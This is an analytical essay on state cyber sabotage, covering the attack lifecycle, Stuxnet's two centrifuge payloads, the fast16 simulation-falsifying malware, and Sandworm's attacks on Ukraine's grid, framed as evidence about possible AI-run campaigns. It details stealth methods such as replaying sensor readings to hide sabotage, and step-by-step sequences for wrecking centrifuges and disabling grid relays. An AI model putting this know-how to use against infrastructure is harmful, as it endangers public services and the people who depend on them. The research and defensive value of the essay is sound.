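# Large-scale state cyber operations from Stuxnet to Volt Typhoon, and what they suggest about AI-run campaigns

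## How a state cyber operation works and how to measure one

In a state cyber operation, a government agency or a group working for one breaks into computers or networks for a political or military purpose. Most of these operations are espionage, in which the intruders copy information and leave everything running. A few destroy data, and fewer still damage machinery or cut off a service such as electricity. The best-known example of physical damage is Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010 that broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Russian operators have since caused blackouts in Ukraine, and a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has gained access to American infrastructure.

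These operations are also the closest thing to evidence about what a campaign run by capable AI systems could do. Using them this way means treating them as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate what a new case of the same kind will probably look like. A city can estimate how late its new tram line will be, for example, by looking at the delays on earlier lines. Cyber operations are an awkward reference class, partly because outsiders see only the ones that somebody found and made public. Public attribution skews the picture further, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations.

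### Espionage, data destruction and sabotage

As a rule of thumb, Rid and Buchanan (2014) suggest in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that spies avoid imposing direct costs on the victim so they can keep collecting information, while saboteurs try to make those costs as high as possible. The usual tool for destroying data is a wiper, malicious code that destroys data or stops a machine from starting. A company can lose thousands of office computers to a wiper while all its pumps and turbines still work. To sabotage physical machinery, attackers go through an industrial control system, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, breakers and centrifuges.

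Early on, a victim can hardly tell which of these is under way. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. Everything in the first would pass for an intelligence operation, since the intruders get in, look around and take documents. A spy may stop there, and so may a saboteur who is waiting for orders. The saboteur's approach is called prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. The traces can look much the same in both cases, so the defender has to guess the intruders' intention.

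### From target to recovery

Suppose a state expects a crisis with a neighbour and wants to be able to hold up operations at the neighbour's main naval port for three days. The port guards its own network well, but it buys its water from a city utility with one treatment plant, twelve pumping stations and 200,000 customers. The planners decide to target the utility. According to Assante and Lee, attackers making such a choice weigh the effort against the likelihood of technical success and the risk of detection.

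The team begins reconnaissance in January, mostly from a desk. It uses tender documents, staff profiles on social media, and search engines that index internet-connected devices to learn which firm maintains the pumps and which make of controller the utility has installed.

In March the team gains its first access with a password it stole from the maintenance firm. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on industrial networks, lists other ways in: deceptive emails, flaws in internet-facing equipment, badly secured remote access, infected USB drives and supply-chain compromise, which is tampering with software or services that victims already trust. Attackers most prize zero-days, software flaws they can exploit before the maker knows of them or has a fix. Simpler methods are often enough. CyOTE (2025), a US programme that studies attacks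 on industrial equipment, describes a real case from March 2019 at a rural water district in Kansas. A former employee logged in from outside with shared credentials that nobody had revoked, shut down the treatment process and turned off a filter. The utility said that customers' drinking water was unaffected.

The stolen password gives the hypothetical team access to one computer in the utility's offices, but other computers control the pumps. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The team does this by hand, collecting more passwords along the way. It could have used a worm, which is malicious code that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, but a worm may also spread to places its makers didn't intend.

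The intruders now have to stay hidden for as long as they need access. One method is living off the land, which means using the network's own administrative tools, with little or no malware, to look like normal staff. Assante and Lee noted in 2015 that intruders could already manage without malware by using PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. Capable intruders also keep several lines of communication open in case defenders find one and close it. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the intruder's discovery.

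By August the team has copied the pump controllers' programs and the plant's drawings, and most of the work moves to its own facilities. This is the second of Assante and Lee's stages, in which attackers use the stolen data to build a payload (the part of the code that does the harm) and test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. Defenders rarely see this work because it happens outside their network. The invented team orders the same model of controller, connects it to a pump and tests until February.

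Then nothing happens for seven months, because there is no crisis. When one comes in September, the team freezes the operators' screens, stops the pumps at eight stations and runs a wiper on 400 office computers to slow down the repair. Staff drive out to the stations and start the pumps by hand. The water is back after nine hours.

Working out what happened can take far longer than restoring service. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes an attack that shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant. The plant's operators reacted so quickly that the 50,000 residents it supplies never lost their heating. CERT Polska then needed more than three months to find the attackers' route, which ran through a private mobile-data network.

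### Why access is not enough

The hypothetical attackers only stopped some pumps. Bursting a water main would have been much harder because of how a plant controls its equipment. Sensors take measurements, such as the pressure in a pipe. A small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, compares the reading with its program and sends commands to the pump. Operators follow the process on a screen and can step in.

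An attacker who wants to break equipment can send harmful commands, rewrite the controller's program, or feed the controller false readings so that it raises the pressure too high. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) adds that the attacker must also keep the operators from reacting in time and get past the safety equipment, some of which, like a mechanical relief valve, has no network connection. To rupture a pipeline, the attacker must know how much pressure it can withstand, which pumps feed that section, what protocol the pumps use and which safety features could prevent the rupture. Sabotage with a precise effect therefore requires both hacking skill and knowledge of industrial engineering, while a wiper may need only network access. Intruders have spent as long as seven months inside a target before striking.

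In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) tried to find out what such knowledge consists of by building a small test installation from commercial equipment and going through it as an attacker would. A copy of the controller's program from an engineer's laptop included notes, such as which memory address belonged to "Valve number 2", but the same program taken directly from the controller could be a bare list of addresses that was extremely difficult to interpret. No single device held all the information the attacker needed. To hide a physical change, the attacker first had to stop both the local screen and the remote monitoring station from showing it, which meant understanding those as well. Deleting log files, as an intruder in an office network might, would not have hidden the change. The installation was far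 simpler than a working plant, so if anything the exercise understates the work involved.

Real attackers have had trouble with this. Cary and Cebul recount how, in 2017, intruders targeting the safety controllers of a Saudi oil and gas plant made a mistake in their own code, and the safety system shut the plant down without lasting damage. But the requirement is not absolute. The developers of the malware behind the 2016 Kyiv blackout had gaps in their knowledge of the grid and worked around some of them with modules that identified devices by guessing their names. The more exact the intended effect, the more an attacker has to know, so switching equipment off is easier than breaking it in a chosen way.

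Engineering differences also limit how far a physical attack can spread. Two factories that make the same product may have quite different control systems, so a payload for one will usually need rework for the other. Shared equipment reduces this rework but does not eliminate it. The safety device in the Saudi case was used at 18,000 other sites, and the attackers would still have had to modify their code for each new target.

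### Four measures

Comparing such different operations requires common measures. Smeets (2018) observes in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* that malicious code has no unit equivalent to a nuclear warhead's explosive yield, because the harm depends on the target. Operations can still be compared by what they reached, how long they took, what physical effects they had and what the attacker gained.

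| Measure | Definition | The invented water attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How many machines, organisations or people an operation reached | One utility, eight pumping stations, 400 office computers, 130,000 people without water |
| Preparation time | The time from the start of work on an operation to its intended effect | 20 months |
| Physical effect | Damage to equipment or interruption of a physical service, as distinct from loss of data | Nine hours without water; no broken equipment |
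| Strategic payoff | What the attacking state gained towards its political or military aim | None: the port had two days' water in its own tanks and the ships sailed on time |

The 400 wiped computers count towards scale but not towards physical effect, however much they cost to replace. Preparation took 20 months, but the attackers spent seven of those waiting for a crisis, so a faster team would not have struck any earlier. The dwell time is 18 months, measured from the break-in in March until the utility discovers it. Other operations need no long stay in the victim's network. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* adopts the scholar Daniel Moore's distinction between presence-based operations, which begin with lengthy intrusions, and event-based ones, in which the attacker sends a payload for immediate effect. Someone still has to build the payload beforehand, and outsiders seldom know when that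 work began.

Strategic payoff is the hardest of the four to measure. Smeets finds no single way to measure strategic value, which can mean either support for a national strategy or influence on the outcome of a conflict. He also warns against asking whether a cyber operation decided a war by itself, a test that armies, navies and air forces mostly fail too. Measuring the gain against the attacker's own aim avoids this problem. By that measure, the same nine hours without water would be a success if the state had only wanted to frighten the city. But the aim often has to be inferred. Rid and Buchanan point out that a brief power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

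### Who did it

To judge payoff at all, one has to know whose operation it was. A handful of state bodies recur in the large cases:

- Sandworm is a hacking group that Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm* places within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.
- The SVR is Russia's foreign intelligence service.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, and Cyber Command conducts the American military's cyber operations.
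- Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit.
- "Typhoon" is the surname that Microsoft gives to groups it links to the Chinese state, as in Volt Typhoon.

Attribution means identifying who carried out an operation. Rid and Buchanan argue that it comes in degrees, and they separate three levels: how the intruders got in, what kind of operation it was, and who is responsible and why. Technical traces can often establish how the intruders got in. Certainty tends to fall at each later level, because log files don't record motives or chains of command.

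The attacks on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 show that careful investigators can reach different conclusions about who was responsible. ESET (2026), a security company, studied a wiper used in the attacks and attributed them to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the wiper resembled the group's earlier work. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* judged that resemblance too weak. Its investigators found that the hijacked servers and routers used in the attacks overlapped heavily with those of another group, Static Tundra. Analysts link that group to a different Russian service, the FSB (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm had some part in the attacks. Both lines of evidence point to Russia, so the attribution to Russia is more certain than the attribution to a particular agency. A second wiper from the same campaign did not help identify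 the attackers, because CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in the code and thought that a large language model had probably written most of it.

The amount of evidence made public varies widely between cases. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) notes that investigators may draw on human sources and intercepted communications as well as technical forensics. A government that publishes such intelligence may lose the source. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran's cyber activities a few paragraphs later, but gave no evidence connecting the two. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers and gave details of victims and stolen files, though the security company Mandiant had published more forensic detail on the same unit 15 months earlier.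 Companies have a commercial reason to publish their evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some official government attributions mention evidence or include how likely the conclusion is.

Victims and governments also spend more on investigating attacks that cause damage. But even in a famous case, readers may be unable to check the evidence. Much of the public account of who built Stuxnet comes from journalists such as David Sanger, who quoted an unnamed participant in the operation.

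## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) pieces together the political background to Stuxnet from books by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. In the 2000s Iran was installing centrifuges at Natanz to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The US government feared that Iran would build a bomb, and Israel was pressing for a military strike on the plant. President George W. Bush could support a strike or continue with diplomacy, which might not reassure Israel and might leave Iran free to expand its programme. He asked his staff for a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation to gain time, reportedly code-named Olympic Games.

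### A plant built to tolerate breakdowns

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier and lighter uranium isotopes begin to separate. Iran's model, the IR-1, is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) studied Stuxnet's code alongside photographs and film from inside Natanz, and concluded that Iran had never made the IR-1 run reliably. Iran built new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke, and designed the plant to keep working despite the breakages.

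Iran grouped the centrifuges at Natanz into cascades of 164, arranged in 15 stages that each enriched the gas a little further. Every centrifuge had three valves that shut when it began to vibrate, so that engineers could replace it while the others kept running. But when several machines in one stage dropped out, gas built up and the pressure rose in the rest, so Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve to let out the excess. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching without this arrangement, called the Cascade Protection System, which was the first thing Stuxnet attacked.

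### Getting in and finding the target

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code inside. Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from a Windows computer, often a laptop. An attacker who infects that computer can reach the controller. Someone had to install the earliest known version of Stuxnet on such a computer, or pass on a USB stick with an infected configuration file for Siemens controllers. Zetter reports in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that a Dutch mole put the code on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

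By 2009 the attackers had turned Stuxnet into a worm that copied itself across local networks and through USB sticks, even to computers without the Siemens software. It exploited several zero-days in Windows, and stolen digital certificates let it pass as a legitimate driver. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who configured the plant's controllers, or had never had it to those who set up the rotor drives. They infected contractors instead. These firms had weaker security than Natanz, and their engineers would eventually plug a laptop or USB stick into the plant's equipment.

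Most of the computers that Stuxnet infected had nothing to do with uranium, and on those the sabotage code had nothing to act on. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) use the security company Symantec's dossier on the code to explain how the 2009 version recognised its target. Stuxnet looked for a particular Siemens processor with a particular communications module attached. It attacked only if that module controlled enough frequency converters (the power supplies that set a motor's speed) made by Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Iran. According to Langner, the attackers needed no zero-days at the controller level, because the controllers' normal features let them do everything they wanted.

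The worm eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Albright and his co-authors call this spread unintentional, but Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers expected and accepted it. He points out that Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that already had a trusted connection, so contractors must have carried it from Natanz to their other clients. It also sent its makers the name and address of each infected machine, which they could use to look for nuclear sites they didn't know about.

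The attackers could not take the code back, however. Stuxnet had no function for removing itself from a controller, and in August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider cut off the servers the attackers had been using to direct it.

### Closing the valves

The earlier payload ran on the Siemens S7-417, a large controller that handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The code inserted itself between the controller's own program and the wiring. For most of the time it passed signals through unchanged and waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant. When those conditions arrived, the attack went as follows:

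1. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The controller's program, the alarms and the operators' screens all received the recording.
2. It closed the valves on every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages. Gas still flowed into the cascade but could no longer leave.
3. It shut off more centrifuges in the other stages, except the one where gas entered, and the pressure in the remaining machines climbed.
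4. It kept the exhaust valves closed. Separate small pressure controllers operated these valves, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure looked normal.
5. It watched the state of the centrifuges, most likely through their vibration sensors, and ended the attack before the damage became catastrophic.

Higher pressure forces more gas into each centrifuge and puts more stress on the rotor wall. At room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibar, and letting it solidify would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once.

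The payload depended on the exact number of stages and centrifuges in a cascade, so it would have stopped working when Iran later changed those numbers. Langner also concludes that building it required a full test cascade running on real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Whether the payload ever broke a rotor at Natanz is unknown.

### Changing the speed

The 2009 payload was much simpler and targeted a different system. Each cascade had one smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, which controlled the frequency converters that set the speed of the 164 motors. An IR-1 normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Stuxnet commanded 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes, then restored the normal speed. About 27 days later, it commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm and speed back up, which took fifty minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle started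 over.

Both halves of the cycle can break a rotor. At 84,600 revolutions per minute, the wall of the rotor moves at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium tube fails at between 440 and 450. Slowing down is dangerous because an IR-1 has several critical speeds below its working speed at which it vibrates, and it can break each time it crosses one. But the machines may not have reached the speeds the code ordered. Albright and colleagues doubt that the motors could reach the top speed within fifteen minutes, though the speed they did reach may have been enough to break rotors. The slowdown may have reduced the speed by less than 12,000 revolutions per minute before that phase ended.

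This payload hid itself more crudely. It suspended the controller's program for up to an hour, so the memory that supplied the operators' screens stopped updating. The screens kept showing the last normal speed, which looked right because a healthy centrifuge runs at a constant speed. Stuxnet also switched off the converters' warnings.

The 21-second recording belonged to a different payload from the one that changed the rotors' speed, but many accounts combine the two. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and Aanonsen's otherwise useful summary repeats a version of it. The difference matters for judging how careful the attackers were, because the attack on rotor speed could be detected. Engineers would eventually have found a controller that stopped running its program for an hour, and staff in the hall could even have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down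 if they had taken off their ear protection.

### Where the figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from

Albright and his co-authors worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. They based their estimate on the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz. The trouble was concentrated in module A26, a section of the plant with 18 cascades. In June 2009, 12 of them were enriching uranium. By November only six were, although the other 12 were still under vacuum, which usually means that the centrifuges were spinning without gas. The IAEA's February 2010 report listed 11 cascades as disconnected.

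Those 11 cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, so Iran disconnected many more than the estimated 1,000. That estimate covers the machines that Iran removed and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010, which the authors infer had broken. Camera evidence supports this inference. Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that UN officials had watched through the inspectors' cameras as Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges within six months. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, so 1,000 is about 11.5 per cent of them.

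Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate of IR-1 centrifuges at up to ten per cent a year, or about 870 machines in a plant of that size. Albright and colleagues therefore have to explain why Iran lost more than that in a few months, mostly in module A26. They consider a faulty batch of parts or poor assembly, but neither explains very well why the machines there ran acceptably at first and failed so late.

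The code offers better evidence. It contains a normal operating frequency of 1,064 hertz, which matches the figure for the IR-1 that a government official who followed Iran's programme had given the institute in 2008, two years before Stuxnet was discovered. The top speed set in the code is almost exactly the speed at which an IR-1 rotor fails. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

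The institute could not confirm that Natanz used frequency converters from the two companies whose products Stuxnet was written to target, and the IAEA didn't know either. Langner adds that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the code infected, and that in theory the problems of 2009 could have had a different cause. Stuxnet very probably broke centrifuges at Natanz, and 1,000 is a good estimate of how many Iran removed, but we can only guess how many of those it would have lost without Stuxnet.

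### The case for deliberate slowness

Stuxnet did not destroy the plant, and Langner argues that the attackers never tried to. He calls it a low-yield weapon, meant to shorten the life of the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

His best evidence is in the valve payload. The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges just by letting the pressure go on rising, but they wrote code to monitor the machines closely and stop in time. Mass destruction would have given them away, since Iranian engineers would have found solidified gas in the wreckage and worked out the cause fairly easily. The speed payload left the Cascade Protection System running, so that it could still isolate broken machines and limit the damage. The attackers could have disabled it with a small part of the code they already had for this.

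He also points to Iran's spare centrifuges. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that breaking every running machine at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

All of this is inferred from code and inventories, and it fits the valve attack better than the speed attack. The valve attack contains an explicit stopping point. The speed attack commands speeds close to the limit of what the rotors' metal can withstand, which is hard to square with an aim of gentle wear, even if the motors never reached those speeds. Langner thinks that by 2009 the attackers' priorities had changed and they no longer worried much about discovery. He speculates that other people had taken charge, and that they may have become more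 interested in finding out what such weapons could do than in Natanz itself.

### What the delay was worth

A few months later, the institute judged that the attack had a significant effect and helped to slow the programme, but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Langner put the effect higher, at two years. Both assessments are hard to reconcile with the plant's output. Production of low-enriched uranium, the grade that power reactors use, increased between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges in A26 were failing. Warrick described a quick recovery, in which hundreds of new machines arrived despite sanctions and production stayed steady or rose slightly over the year.

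The strongest sceptic is Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, who examined the inspection data. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. She also suggested that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she reasoned that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have encouraged Iran to improve its security. The number of centrifuges and the stockpile of low-enriched uranium both grew after the discovery. The Cato Institute puts the stockpile at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013.

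Those figures rule out a crippling blow but not a delay, because a stockpile can grow tenfold and still be smaller than it would have been. Albright and colleagues noticed that output stayed far below what the IR-1s should have achieved, and that during 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product. Iran also stopped enriching for up to a week in November 2010 without giving a reason, a halt that Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) tentatively connect with Stuxnet. Even so, the plant increased production while replacing a tenth of its machines, so a delay of some months fits the record better than a delay of two years.

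Slowing uranium enrichment was only part of the aim. If Bush mainly wanted to give Israel a reason to hold off on a strike, the operation's success depended on whether Israeli leaders believed it was working, which cannot be determined from inspection reports. Zetter similarly describes the goal as gaining time to bring Iran back to negotiations. A modest delay could have mattered a good deal for these purposes, but it is very difficult to show that the cyber operation, rather than diplomacy or sanctions, postponed a strike.

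In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay uses Stuxnet, the best-documented case, to argue that cyber operations add a little to the power of states that are already strong. Many writers at the time held that the internet favours weak states, because attacking is cheap, defending is hard and anonymous attackers need not fear retaliation. Lindsay argues that turning malicious code into a working weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people assumed. He also finds that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is working and both sides want to avoid open war. Stuxnet fits this account well. The attackers were a superpower and its well-equipped ally, they chose code because they wanted to avoid an air strike, and they got at best what Lindsay calls "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment.

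Langner agrees that Stuxnet took a state's resources, above all for intelligence and testing. But he thinks others can reuse its methods without those resources if they attack ordinary factories and give up precision and reliability to hit more targets. A single case from 2010 cannot settle this disagreement.

### fast16 and the falsified simulations

Lindsay later proposed, in the abstract of a talk at the Hertie School, that Stuxnet makes more sense as one part of two decades of covert campaigns. In 2026 researchers described what looks like another part, a piece of malware from 2005 called fast16, which falsified calculations rather than breaking machinery. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis in April, and Symantec worked out the malware's purpose a month later.

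The victims were engineers using LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that simulate crashes, explosions and other violent events. Both programs can also simulate the core of a nuclear weapon. In an implosion bomb, high explosives squeeze a ball of uranium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. A designer who can't test this physically has to rely on simulations.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) explains how the code reached the right machines. Once inside a network, it copied itself to other Windows computers through shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords. It stayed within the local network and did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products. The spreading was also meant to hide the sabotage, since an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another infected computer would get the same wrong answer.

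On each computer, fast16 altered programs as Windows read them from the disk. It had 101 patching rules, each of which looked for a particular sequence of machine instructions, then either noted an address or diverted the program into the attackers' own code. Symantec's *Fast16* sorts the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. One group covers an older build but seems to have been added after the group for a newer build. Symantec's researchers suggest that an engineer may have blamed the software for strange results and gone back to the previous version, and that the attackers then added rules for it. If so, somebody was telling the attackers which version the engineers were using.

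The falsification was so selective that a simulated car crash would have come out correctly. In LS-DYNA, the main routine acted only if the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. Even then, it did nothing until a certain quantity in the simulation had risen to five times its starting value and the simulated material had then reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec notes that it reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion device.

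Above that threshold, fast16 reduced the pressure values in the results by a proportion that grew linearly with density and would leave one per cent of the true figure at a density of 60. A simulation that peaked at 33 would therefore have shown about 90 per cent of the true pressure. The versions for AUTODYN used the same threshold with different slopes.

How the engineers interpreted the false figures is less clear than some reports suggest. Zetter, following Albright and the Symantec researchers, writes that the figures would have persuaded the engineers that a workable design had failed, so they wasted time fixing a problem that did not exist. But when Symantec tested the code, the simulated material became more compressed than it should have been, which could make a bad design look good. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just results that made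 no sense. Albright thinks errors of one to five per cent would have gone unnoticed. Symantec is less sure, because changing one value without changing the related ones produces inconsistencies that an expert might spot.

SentinelOne's description of fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zetter counts from when its makers were working on it and calls the two operations contemporaneous. The main component of fast16 carries a compilation date of 30 August 2005. In November 2005 somebody registered the internet domains later used to control Stuxnet. Early in 2006 the Americans ran a sabotage test and showed Bush the results. The developers updated the code in May, and by the autumn of 2007 it was in Iran. On these dates Stuxnet needed about two years of preparation before it entered its target and about four before the losses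 in module A26. The two programs could well have belonged to a single effort against Iran's nuclear programme, with Stuxnet aimed at the fuel and fast16 at the bomb design.

That depends on who wrote fast16 and whom it targeted, and neither is proven. The evidence on authorship is a list of driver names that leaked from the NSA in 2017. The list was meant to help the agency's operators recognise other hacking tools they might find on a target's computer, and its advice for fast16 was, in effect, to carry on. That advice would make sense if fast16 were an American or allied tool, but it doesn't prove that it was.

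Albright considers Iran the most likely target because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's own analysis, republished in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran only a credible target. One difficulty is that American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German agencies, however, believed that Iran had resumed the work in 2005. Albright takes a middle position, that a much smaller programme continued with computer simulations alone, which would have made the simulations especially valuable to sabotage.

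Days after SentinelOne's publication, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* worked out much of the mathematics correctly but wrongly guessed that the code made materials look stronger than they were, so that real structures would fail early. Albright now thinks it very unlikely that the false results reached any real device. He expects that they wasted time and damaged morale, and that engineers in 2005 would have blamed each other or the software before they suspected sabotage. Nobody has yet shown that this happened, or how many months of work were lost.

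## Attacks on electricity in Ukraine and Poland, 2015 to 2025

Stuxnet's developers had to learn how to break one model of centrifuge. Cutting off electricity takes less study because every grid already has switches that do this. A circuit breaker in a substation disconnects a power line, either automatically when there is a fault or on command from a control room that may be many kilometres away. An intruder who can send that command can black out a town without damaging any equipment.

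Sandworm, a GRU hacking group, attacked Ukraine's electricity supply in 2015, 2016 and 2022. In December 2025, attackers who were very probably Russian tried a different kind of attack in Poland.

### December 2015: opening the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015 three regional electricity distributors in western Ukraine lost control of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructed the attack from public evidence. According to eWeek's summary of their work, the attackers took about 27 substations offline.

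Deceptive emails had put the BlackEnergy 3 malware on the distributors' office computers, giving the intruders lasting access. They collected passwords and studied the networks. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) says the intrusion began at least six months before the blackout. On the day of the blackout, the attackers logged in with stolen credentials and operated the control software remotely, according to Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*. They opened the breakers manually, through the same screens the distributors' staff used.

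The attackers also worked to slow the repair. The Washington Times (2016) reported that they installed malware to keep technicians from noticing the attack, and flooded one distributor's customer-service centre with phone calls so that customers could not report outages. A wiper called KillDisk erased data. The attackers also tampered with firmware, the built-in software of the control equipment. According to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, the tampering forced staff to switch to manual operation and restore power on site.

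The companies restored power in one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes. About 80,000 customers of one distributor, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, waited six hours. The damage to the control systems lasted longer, and all three companies were still running under constraints two months later, according to an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The American team behind the alert relied on interviews and documents and could not independently review the technical evidence.

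The attack brought Russia no obvious gain. CCDCOE thinks the hackers most likely wanted to test remote operations against Ukraine's energy infrastructure. The attack succeeded as a test, but it also showed how quickly people could restore power by hand. One analyst thinks Sandworm planned its next attack around this manual recovery.

### Industroyer and the relays

In December 2016, Sandworm attacked Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry power to regional distributors. OT Security Notes gives the date as 17 December and the target as the Pivnichna substation in the Kyiv region. The attack cut off about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for an hour.

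This time software opened the breakers. ESET named it Industroyer, and the industrial security company Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE. It contained the protocols that substation equipment uses for its commands, so it could operate breakers without a person clicking through a control screen. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, writes in *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) that it was the first known malware aimed at an electric grid. No earlier attack on a grid had used malware to produce the physical effect itself. (CCDCOE's account of 2015 has malware disconnecting a substation, which does not fit with this.)

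In principle, code like this is more useful than an attacker working manually, because it can run at many substations at once and be reused wherever the equipment follows the same protocols. But Slowik calls the malware's direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done. The developers' patchy knowledge of the grid was probably part of the reason.

The attackers may have been trying to cause much more than an hour's blackout. SecurityWeek describes three components of the malware: one to open the breakers, a wiper that deleted configuration files to make recovery harder, and a tool meant to make Siemens protective relays stop responding by exploiting a known flaw. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips the breaker when they become dangerous.

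On its own, disabling the relays would have done nothing to lines that were already dead. Slowik's explanation depends on the order of events:

1. Industroyer opens the breakers and the power goes off.
2. The wiper leaves the operators unable to see or control the substation from their screens.
3. The relay tool disables the protection.
4. Crews do what they did in 2015 and close the breakers by hand, which puts power back on lines that no longer have protection. A surge could then damage equipment that is slow to replace.

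In a paper published by Dragos, Slowik therefore treats the blackout as only the first step of an attack on the transmission system's protection. In an article reprinted by the Information Professionals Association, he told a reporter that the tools and their sequence "strongly indicate" an attempt to do more than turn off the lights for a few hours. The relay attack failed, so the fourth step could not follow.

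Slowik infers all this from the code, as Langner did with Stuxnet, and the same caution applies. But it is hard to think of another good reason to disable relays on lines the attackers had just switched off. His argument is weaker on how much damage would have followed. Even with the relays disabled, there would have been damage only if the crews closed the breakers into a fault or an overload, and the attackers could not be sure of that. If he is right about the aim, Sandworm achieved far less in 2016 than it wanted, at least partly because of its own technical mistakes.

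### 2022: a failed sequel and a simpler method

Sandworm tried a new version of the malware, Industroyer2, on a Ukrainian energy company in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team, stopped the attack with help from ESET and Microsoft, so how it would have affected the power supply is unknown. While responding, CERT-UA found a script that Sandworm had often used to spread wipers through a victim's own Windows administration system. As in 2015 and 2016, Sandworm combined the attack on the grid with an operation to destroy data.

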